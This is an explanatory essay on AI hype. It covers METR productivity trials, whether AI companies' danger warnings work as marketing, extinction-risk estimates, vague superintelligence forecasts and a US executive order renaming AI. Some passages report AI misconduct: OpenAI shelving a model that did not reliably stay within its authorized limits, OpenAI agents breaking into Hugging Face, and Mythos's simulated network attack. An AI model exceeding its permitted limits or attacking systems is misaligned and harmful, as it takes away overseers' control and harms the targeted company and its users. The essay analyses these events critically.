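The programmers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

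The gap between belief and measurement was the most useful result, because many claims about AI rest on what users say. The slowdown applied to a narrow group, experts working on familiar code with the tools available from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same programmers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February and called them "very weak evidence" about the size of any improvement.

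| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the new results rules out a slowdown. A bigger problem was that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing the city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Because the missing people and tasks were likely the ones AI helped most, METR thinks the real speedup was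 probably larger than it measured.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) found posts presenting METR's February update as new research that showed an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the more favorable of two results, which was based on 10 people, and left out METR's warning that the data were unreliable. Meanwhile, people who remembered the first trial often missed the update. The Birchtree blogger recalled that the slowdown found in the first trial had been "all over the place" but came across the update only months later.

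In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much value AI added, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### Judging a claim by its camp

In his essay, Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He accused the first group of taking "phony comfort" in believing that AI would soon disappear. He argued that they could stop worrying about what AI might do because they had persuaded themselves that it did nothing. Against this view, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the enormous sums companies were investing, and uses such as restoring the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS.

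This evidence shows that generative AI is useful and in demand. It is little help in predicting whether the technology will lead to superintelligence, and Newton admitted that nobody knew. He also noted that investors have been wrong about whole industries before.

The skeptics replied that Newton had described hardly any of them. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, granted that parts of the essay were "dead-on" but objected to being stereotyped. Newton had conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Benjamin Riley, whose response Willison (2024) summarizes, counted at least nine kinds of skeptic. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

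Others doubted that skepticism was comfortable. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* says that some skeptics have damaged their careers by speaking up. The writer Ed Zitron argued that optimism was the comforting belief, according to a summary on daily.dev. Each belief may comfort some people, but that isn't evidence of how good the technology is.

Sorting people into camps also causes misunderstandings. One tech worker who commented on Read's newsletter explained that by "AI is fake" he meant the AI *industry*, whose finances he thought depended on a fantasy about AGI. He had recently used a chatbot and found it handy. A reader who had put him in the "fake and sucks" camp would have responded by listing things AI can do, which he didn't deny.

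Newton was right that generative AI would not soon fade away, and Marcus, whom he quotes as saying that AI "will soon flame out", was wrong. But Marcus also made a more careful argument, telling Newton that AI would certainly improve but generative AI might not, and that improving generative AI would probably take something beyond more data and computing power. That argument is still unresolved, and neither ChatGPT's popularity nor a disappointing product launch can settle it.

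## Do AI companies gain by warning that their products are dangerous?

AI companies probably gain attention by warning that their products are dangerous, and they may gain investment, but there is little direct evidence of how much. A warning that a product could kill everyone implies that the product is extremely powerful, which is what a company raising money wants investors to believe. Even so, most of the people who gave such warnings in 2026 seem to have meant them, and government testers confirmed part of what Anthropic said about its most alarming model.

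### The case that the warnings are advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Jacobin. For instance, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds accepts the seller's boast that the app is irresistible. The critic may dislike the company and earn nothing from it. In September 2026, Richard Seymour and others applied the word to warnings from the companies' own staff, a more serious charge because staff stand to gain.

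*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives perhaps the most careful version of the argument that AI companies gain from these warnings. AI is enormously expensive to build, and profits don't yet justify the expense, so the companies have to persuade people that the technology will be worth it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars. Investors wouldn't pay that much for a slightly better search engine, but they might for a machine that could end civilization. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

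A warning may also be more convincing than a boast. Parmy Olson's Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to skeptical or educated people. Marx adds that stories about rogue AI get press coverage and impress potential investors.

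Seymour argues that investors fund something that might kill them because the companies use the danger to justify the work. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, the argument goes, careful people should build it before careless people do, and they need money to do it. In IBTimes' *Firms And Researchers At Odds Over Superhuman AI*, the computer scientist Kristian Kersting similarly complains that the companies present AI as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them.

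Philip Ball, in Prospect, is more concerned with who counts as an expert. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that interviewers respond to its staff with awe and rarely ask how they know what they claim. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Their jobs do give them a conflict of interest, but they also see systems months before anyone else, so it would be a mistake to ignore what they report about those systems.

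Critics also accuse the companies of using fear to get the laws they want, but they disagree about which laws those are. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* says the industry wants governments to let it regulate itself. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says it wants to frighten lawmakers into passing terrible laws that free rich men from oversight. From the American right, The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* casts suspicion on the call for governments to regulate AI and slow it down. A company might want any of these things, but if no law, a weak law and a strict law would all confirm the accusation, no government action could be evidence against it.

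AI companies don't use fear in their paid advertising, which is one reason to doubt that it sells AI as well as these critics think. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. If fear works as a sales pitch, it must work mainly on investors and governments rather than on people choosing a chatbot.

The investment may have come before the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the boom: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. In May, The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising historic sums while warning about AI's dangers. That is true, but they could also do both if rapid progress were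 causing the investment and the warnings.

### How could anyone tell advertising from alarm?

The rival explanation is that people who warn about AI are worried about it. In the same AFP report, carried by IBTimes, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested why people inside the companies might expect more from AI than academics do: those who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to go and work on them. That would explain the difference without anyone lying. It would also make a hundred worried employees much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view independently, since many of the employees took the job partly because they already held that view.

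Both explanations can be true of the same warning. An employee may be frightened while her employer is happy to see her fear in the newspapers. They do lead to somewhat different expectations, though:

| Evidence | If warnings are mainly advertising | If warnings are mainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives them | People with something to sell, often when raising money | Also people who leave, lose money by it or have nothing to sell |
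| What they cost | Very little, and profitable products go on sale anyway | Companies sometimes give up sales or accept limits |
| What outside testers find | Less than the company claimed | Often roughly what it claimed, though sincere people can be wrong |

The last row is more useful for judging whether a warning is accurate than why someone gave it, since a company can warn of a real danger for cynical reasons or sincerely warn of one that doesn't exist.

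### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

People who think the warnings are marketing often cite GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson writes that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

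GPT-2 fits the advertising explanation fairly well. The warning came from OpenAI itself, brought it a lot of attention and cost it little, since it had no paying customers waiting for the model. But OpenAI had worried about large amounts of cheap, misleading text, not about extinction. It was wrong about how dangerous GPT-2 was but less wrong about where the technology was going, since the internet later filled up with text of that kind, written by better models.

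In April 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim, that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in many programs, web browsers and operating systems, including flaws unknown to the software's makers. Attackers could use some of these flaws to shut down or take control of computers. Anthropic called the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. It planned to work with technology firms through a program called Project Glasswing to protect important software before a wider release.

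Olson was suspicious because Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing, had promoted the warning with a "slick video", and was acting much as OpenAI had with GPT-2. But she called the evidence unsettling and said it was hard to judge without access to the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, did have access. It gave Mythos a simulated attack on a computer network that took 32 steps to complete. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later test in 6 of 10. If a single failed step ended an attempt, and each step were equally hard, a 30% success rate would require Mythos to get each step right about 96% of the time, because

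0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963.

For a 60% success rate, the figure is about 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often try again after a mistake, so these figures only illustrate how reliable a system has to be to finish a long task.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10 it could be from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap a lot, so the two results alone don't prove that Mythos improved, but they do show that it could carry out the whole attack, which it would be very unlikely to do even once by luck. METR also found that Mythos could complete unusually long software tasks.

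These results support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was good at attacking computer systems, so the company's warning was not the empty boast that the comparison with GPT-2 had suggested. The results don't confirm every flaw that Anthropic said the model had found, or show that a general release would have been a disaster. Success in a simulation also doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company, whose staff might notice the attack and respond.

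The warning's net effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. The company gave up sales by restricting its best model, but gained publicity and closer relationships with some of the world's richest customers. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), tells the public to be wary of companies that sell "risk management while increasing systemic risk". Project Glasswing fits that description, since Anthropic built the dangerous tool and then offered protection from it. The project would also be sensible if Anthropic believed its competitors were a few months from building the same tool.

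Olson had better grounds for doubting another of Anthropic's warnings. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Olson cites a survey of 6,000 American and European executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect on employment in the previous three years. The survey doesn't refute a forecast about the next five years, but it supports Amodei's warning much less than the tests of Mythos supported Anthropic's claim about hacking.

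### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that his warning was not new, but this time it reached a huge audience.

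The advertising explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He had left the company, accused it of recklessness, and asked governments to slow it down. According to NDTV, he also left before his Anthropic shares had vested, which means he didn't yet fully own them. Giving up the shares makes a simple financial motive unlikely, but it doesn't prove he was sincere, because he could still have gained fame. Gary Marcus, who rarely accepts the industry's claims, thought Coxon exaggerated how soon AI could do such things. But according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he found Coxon's account of how the laboratories think plausible and disconcerting.

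When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose his shares as a result, though OpenAI later said he could keep them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* treats OpenAI's agreements as a sign that the company wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. If OpenAI had thought its former employees' fears were good publicity, it would have had little reason to keep them quiet.

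Evan Hubinger's case is less clear, because he still works at Anthropic. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend). This would be strange in an advertisement, but Seymour thinks Anthropic approved the statement, and it does present the company as honest and its future products as immensely powerful. Another employee, Samuel Marks, said that senior staff were generally more worried than junior ones. That fits either explanation, because senior staff probably know more about the technology and also own more shares.

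Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but others changed the estimate when they repeated it. The Irish Times moved the deadline to 2030, *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) attributed the estimate to Coxon, and *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) dropped the "more than". The change of deadline matters most, because if most of the danger comes near the end of the decade, a risk of more than 10% over ten years might mean only 1% or 2% in the first few years.

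No laboratory test can confirm an estimate like Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, called it "not unreasonable". People with good forecasting records have been far less worried. An earlier study involving 89 superforecasters, cited by the Irish Times, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. That study is older than the systems that alarmed people in 2026, but Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times as high and covers a much shorter period. He and Hinton may well be sincere, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. Jones is right that few interviewers asked for the evidence behind the numbers.

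#### What did the companies give up?

Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two would require it to give up much more, but they depend on other people agreeing. Its choice is consistent both with fear of being overtaken by less careful rivals and with wanting credit for caution without losing sales. A coordinated slowdown would also help whoever was ahead when it began. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed a slower pace, but their support did not require them to give anything up.

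OpenAI gave up more later that month, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, and a company that only wanted to look powerful could have announced the danger and sold the model anyway. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits or embarrassment if the model misbehaved in public, but those fears make sense only if it thought the problem was real.

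The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the strongest evidence that at least some of the danger is real and not just marketing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, so the news is unlikely to have started as advertising for OpenAI. Outside investigators later examined the attack, and METR reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

Seymour doesn't deny that the attack happened. In Internazionale's summary, he argues that the models were doing what they had been set up to do, not rebelling, because OpenAI had connected them to tools and loosened their safety restrictions for the test. The Indian Express similarly objects to words like "agents" and "messages", which make software sound human. Both are right that the attack doesn't show that AI wants to be free, but OpenAI had not meant its models to attack a real company. Software doesn't have to want anything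 to do serious damage while pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended, and such damage is a large part of what safety researchers warn about.

Companies also exaggerate stories like this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI escaping human control, describes a social network that its makers promoted as for AI agents only. Later analysis suggested that people were running or directing a significant share of the accounts. The study recommends treating a company's own safety reports like any other claim from an interested party, and checking them against technical evidence from elsewhere. Such evidence supports the account of the Hugging Face attack much better than it supports the claims about the social network.

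#### Did the warnings bring favorable laws?

Trump's "hoax" remark came within a week of Coxon's resignation. If the companies were trying to frighten Washington into protecting them, they had not frightened Trump, whose support they needed most. But at the end of the month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to the Associated Press, Trump described it as a way for the firms to "self-police". That is close to what the Indian Express said the industry wanted, though a president who thinks the danger is fake might have offered the same terms even if the companies had given no warnings.

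Other politicians have used the warnings against the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said in early September that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Sanders argued that the companies' leaders had admitted that they did not fully understand AI and were losing control of it. The warnings gave him an argument for banning the companies' product, which is not a result they would normally want from a publicity strategy.

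### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

Many critics care less about whether the warnings are sincere than about the problems they draw attention away from. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, argues in Prospect that rules based on a "future fantasy" would lead people to neglect the AI they already have. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about money and political attention, and adds that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

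In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely and how serious each outcome was, and those in the third rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

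The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Yes |
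| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | No |
| How serious they would be, second experiment (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| How serious they would be, third experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | No |
| How likely they are, second experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are, third experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold, three or four of those tests would appear to show an effect by chance even if the headlines had none.

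The drop of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's published figures imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop of 0.42 points is unlikely. People in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

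One finding gives Vinsel and Seymour some support, since people who read about extinction came away thinking AI was more powerful in at least one respect. But people can believe that a product could cause a catastrophe without wanting to buy it or invest in it.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes a later experiment with 993 people that comes closer to testing that. Some participants received information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools would weaken students' mathematical skills in the long run. They believed it, but their demand for AI tools hardly changed, while their support for collective restrictions rose. If warnings about extinction work the same way, they would have little effect on sales and would make regulation more popular. But they may work differently, because a warning about weaker mathematical skills doesn't make AI sound powerful.

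Warnings about extinction can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or leave humanity powerless rose from 50% to 70%. Among people new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, so the general public might react differently.

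None of these experiments tests Stilgoe's version of the distraction argument, which is about institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and bias, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reaches much the same conclusion, that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

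Whether extinction warnings have been bad for people AI already harms probably depends on the policy. Rules that require outside testing or limit what an AI agent can access would reduce both present and future dangers, so people worried about either have reason to support them. But funding research into controlling superintelligence does not help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool. Researchers would need to follow budgets, hearings and enforcement cases over several years to find out whether the warnings have left such people worse off.

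## What is being claimed when someone says superintelligence is near?

People who announce that superintelligence is near usually leave out what would count as its arrival, how likely they think it is, or when they expect it. Without those details, nobody can show whether they were right. Several scholars argue that AI companies profit from this vagueness. They may be right, but they have mostly analyzed what company leaders say, without measuring how it affects investors or the public.

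### The five parts of a timeline claim

A forecast of superintelligence needs five parts before anyone can check it:

- **Event:** what will happen.
- **Threshold:** the observation that would settle whether it has happened.
- **Probability:** how likely the speaker thinks it is.
- **Date:** the deadline.
- **Conditions:** what the speaker assumes, such as no international ban on training larger models.

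People often forget that there is no agreed threshold for what counts as superintelligence. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, by contrast, is useful because meteorologists have agreed how much water counts as rain (in the United States, a hundredth of an inch).

In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists this among many conflicting predictions by the leaders of AI companies. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. A generous reading of "a few" as nine thousand would extend the date to 2049. Altman also called this timetable "possible" and said it might take longer, so no outcome could prove him wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been clearer in 2011, when he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

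Altman and Elon Musk said in 2026 that the singularity had already come, a claim that depends on a threshold rather than a date. Demis Hassabis's term "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, without indicating how far. Nick Bostrom, quoted by The Week, thinks it may be impossible to know exactly when we cross into it. He compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveler passes the point of no return without noticing. Physicists can calculate roughly where that point lies from the black hole's mass, but nobody has offered a similar calculation for AI. Gary Marcus did suggest signs to look for when he argued that the singularity hasn't come, because technological growth hasn't accelerated beyond human control and people can still switch AI off.

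Alexandr Wang has claimed that "superintelligence is arriving," and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that AI could soon be "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. He also wrote of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, but no scale can measure that. IQ scores rank people against each other, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

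| Part | Altman, 2024 | Altman and Musk, 2026 | Wang, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Superintelligence | The singularity | AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field |
| Threshold | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Probability | "Possible" | Stated as fact | Stated as fact |
| Date | Anywhere from about 2030 to the 2040s | Already here | Missing |
| Conditions | Missing | Not needed | Partly given |

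Wang used "the next year" to describe when he thought people's choices would matter, not when superintelligence would arrive. His claim is conditional on the industry staying on its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang didn't hint at what the alternative might be.

Here is a version of Wang's claim that someone could score. He has given no probability or date, so the numbers are only illustrations:

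> There is a 60% chance that, before 1 January 2030, a single AI system will produce better work than the best human specialists in at least 40 of 50 fields on a list published in advance. Judges will decide which work is better without knowing who or what produced it. The forecast is void if governments stop companies from training larger models before then.

One common scoring rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast would receive a penalty of 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't. A 95% forecast would receive close to 0 if the event happened and 0.90 if it didn't. A single result proves little, but over many forecasts the penalties show who is overconfident.

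The condition has to be narrow. If the forecast applied only "as long as progress continues", the forecaster could excuse any failure by saying that progress had stopped.

Wang was writing an appeal to his industry, not a forecast, and a warning can be reasonable without a precise date. But he asked people to act within a year, and what they should do depends a lot on whether he thinks the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 5% or 80%.

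### Who gains from vagueness?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AI companies and their investors engage in "deep hype", his term for promises to transform civilization at some undefined time in the future. Ordinary hype is usually about a product or a breakthrough, and it fades when people are disappointed. Nobody can check the promises of deep hype now, so they can attract money and attention for years. Insulin's promoters didn't have that protection, because a narrow product that fails is hard to present as something else.

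He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

In his account, companies can use each of these uncertainties to steer decisions. A company can tell investors that AGI is close enough to warrant a rushed decision, then say it was always a long-term project if it doesn't come. Uncertainty about China helps justify huge projects like Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Uncertainty about human survival lets companies present themselves as guardians. While OpenAI works to bring about a world changed by AI, Altman has also co-founded Worldcoin, a business that offers an identity and financial system for that world.

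Belsunces Gonçalves supports this with statements by AI leaders and the size of investments such as OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. He didn't interview investors or compare AGI companies with similar companies that made more modest promises, so he can't show that vagueness brought in the money. He writes that changes in predicted dates "often reflect funding cycles", but doesn't compare the dates of the predictions with those of the funding rounds. He also mistakenly puts an open letter of 22 March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing held that May. More seriously, he calls AGI "not technically feasible" in one passage and treats its feasibility as controversial in others. If AGI is feasible, some of the claims he calls hype may be premature rather than false.

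It would count against his theory if AI companies with specific, dated targets raised money as easily as those with grand, vague ones, or if investment followed test results and sales instead of speeches. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that a working product helped.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, examines what people use the promise of AGI to justify, and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that humans aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. He concluded that the world should build more data centers, because AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute objects that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least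 had to explain how those fixes would work.

Schmidt's argument weighs a cost now against a possible benefit later. In simplified form, it succeeds if

p × B > C,

where p is the probability that AGI solves the problem, B is the value of solving it, and C is the cost of the attempt. If B is enormous, even a tiny p is enough, which is why the argument seems to defeat every objection. It becomes much weaker once someone has to state p and a date. AGI that has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and would then have to persuade governments to follow its advice, justifies far less pollution than AGI that is certain to solve the problem next year. People who warn of extinction can misuse the same reasoning by putting an enormous loss in place of the benefit.

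The institute's evidence is mostly statements by executives and officials, so it shows that people make this argument but not how often the argument determines a decision. The public doesn't seem to accept the argument. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

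The institute also cites a survey published in March 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AGI is certain to come from bigger models. But it doesn't show that AGI is far off, because researchers can also find new approaches.

### Can a forecast make itself come true?

Sociologists who study expectations argue that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Harro van Lente has studied how promises about a technology guide the work of the people developing it. In his 2016 book *Imagined Futures*, Jens Beckert argues that investors can't know the future, so they act on "fictional expectations", stories about it that they treat as if they were true.

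With AI, the process might work like this:

1. A respected person forecasts that very powerful AI will come soon.
2. Investors and governments who are afraid of missing out pay for chips, data centers and staff.
3. Researchers use these to build better models.
4. The better models make the forecast look right, which attracts more money.

Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers later planned their research around that prediction, so it became partly a target. But they still had to find ways to make smaller components work.

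Belief can raise the money in step 2, but step 3 depends on whether the technology works. In the 1980s, hopes of a general advance in AI and fear of Japanese competition encouraged the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to the AI Now Institute, the initiative failed even by its own standards. Today's AI companies have a better reason to think that money will produce results, because researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that making language models larger improved their performance in a fairly regular way. That finding doesn't establish how much more progress the companies can make this way.

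This account would be less plausible if investors ignored forecasts and responded only to demonstrated results, or if progress depended mainly on ideas that more money couldn't speed up. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Senator Bernie Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as a reason to ban superintelligence. If Congress agreed, a forecast that helped persuade it might turn out wrong because people believed it.

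When Altman predicts superintelligence, he is therefore partly describing how his company plans to spend its money. His forecast is informative about what OpenAI will attempt, but it isn't independent evidence that the attempt will succeed.

### Words with two meanings

Many words have several related meanings, a property linguists call polysemy. This is usually harmless, but in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) discuss cases where speakers gain from it. They call one form of this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

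For example, when a company calls its product an "agent", the public thinks of someone who makes decisions and acts on them. If a critic objects that software can't do that, the company can say it meant the technical sense, a language model that uses tools in a loop. LaCroix and colleagues think the company is responsible if the misunderstanding was easy to foresee, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

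Researchers, too, describe programs with words for human thought. The paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He suggested using a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that the part understood something.

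These examples show that the double meanings exist, but LaCroix and colleagues didn't test what audiences conclude from them. Researchers could describe the same program to some people as "an agent that reasons" and to others as "software that writes intermediate text", then ask both groups what it can do. If the answers were similar, glosslighting would be much less important than LaCroix and colleagues claim.

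"Hallucination", one of its main examples, also fits the theory awkwardly. The word may make software sound human, but it draws attention to a serious defect. LaCroix and colleagues themselves found the term in 1982 research on text processing, decades before companies sold chatbots.

### The US government's new name for AI

"Superintelligence" acquired a second meaning on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Trump told reporters that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

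The order justifies the new name by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems, but applies the name to everything federal law already defined as AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. Even COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, would probably count as Super Intelligence.

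The order changes no law and places no obligations on private companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump has gone further in public, writing in October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November, Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported his claim that the chairman of the SEC would soon make the new term mandatory. A company with an ordinary chatbot might then have to tell investors that it sells Super Intelligence, even though the SEC punishes companies for exaggerating their use of AI.

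Superintelligence in the government's sense has existed for decades, so the statement "superintelligence is here" is true but isn't news. In Bostrom's sense, the same statement, if true, would be one of the most important ever written. The government writes its term as two words, "super intelligence", but the two terms sound the same when spoken. Common Dreams had to explain to its readers that Wang didn't mean Trump's word for AI.

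The order is close to what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting. It presents "Super Intelligence" as far beyond what AI's founders envisioned, while officials can fall back on the term's modest legal definition. That definition may change, since Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one that reflects the abilities of advanced systems. Only Congress could write a new definition into law.

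### Are skeptics any more precise?

Vague language is poor evidence that a field isn't making progress. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally start with inexact everyday words and refine them later. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909, more than 40 years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and biologists learned a great deal about genes in the meantime. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding, but researchers still built programs that worked.

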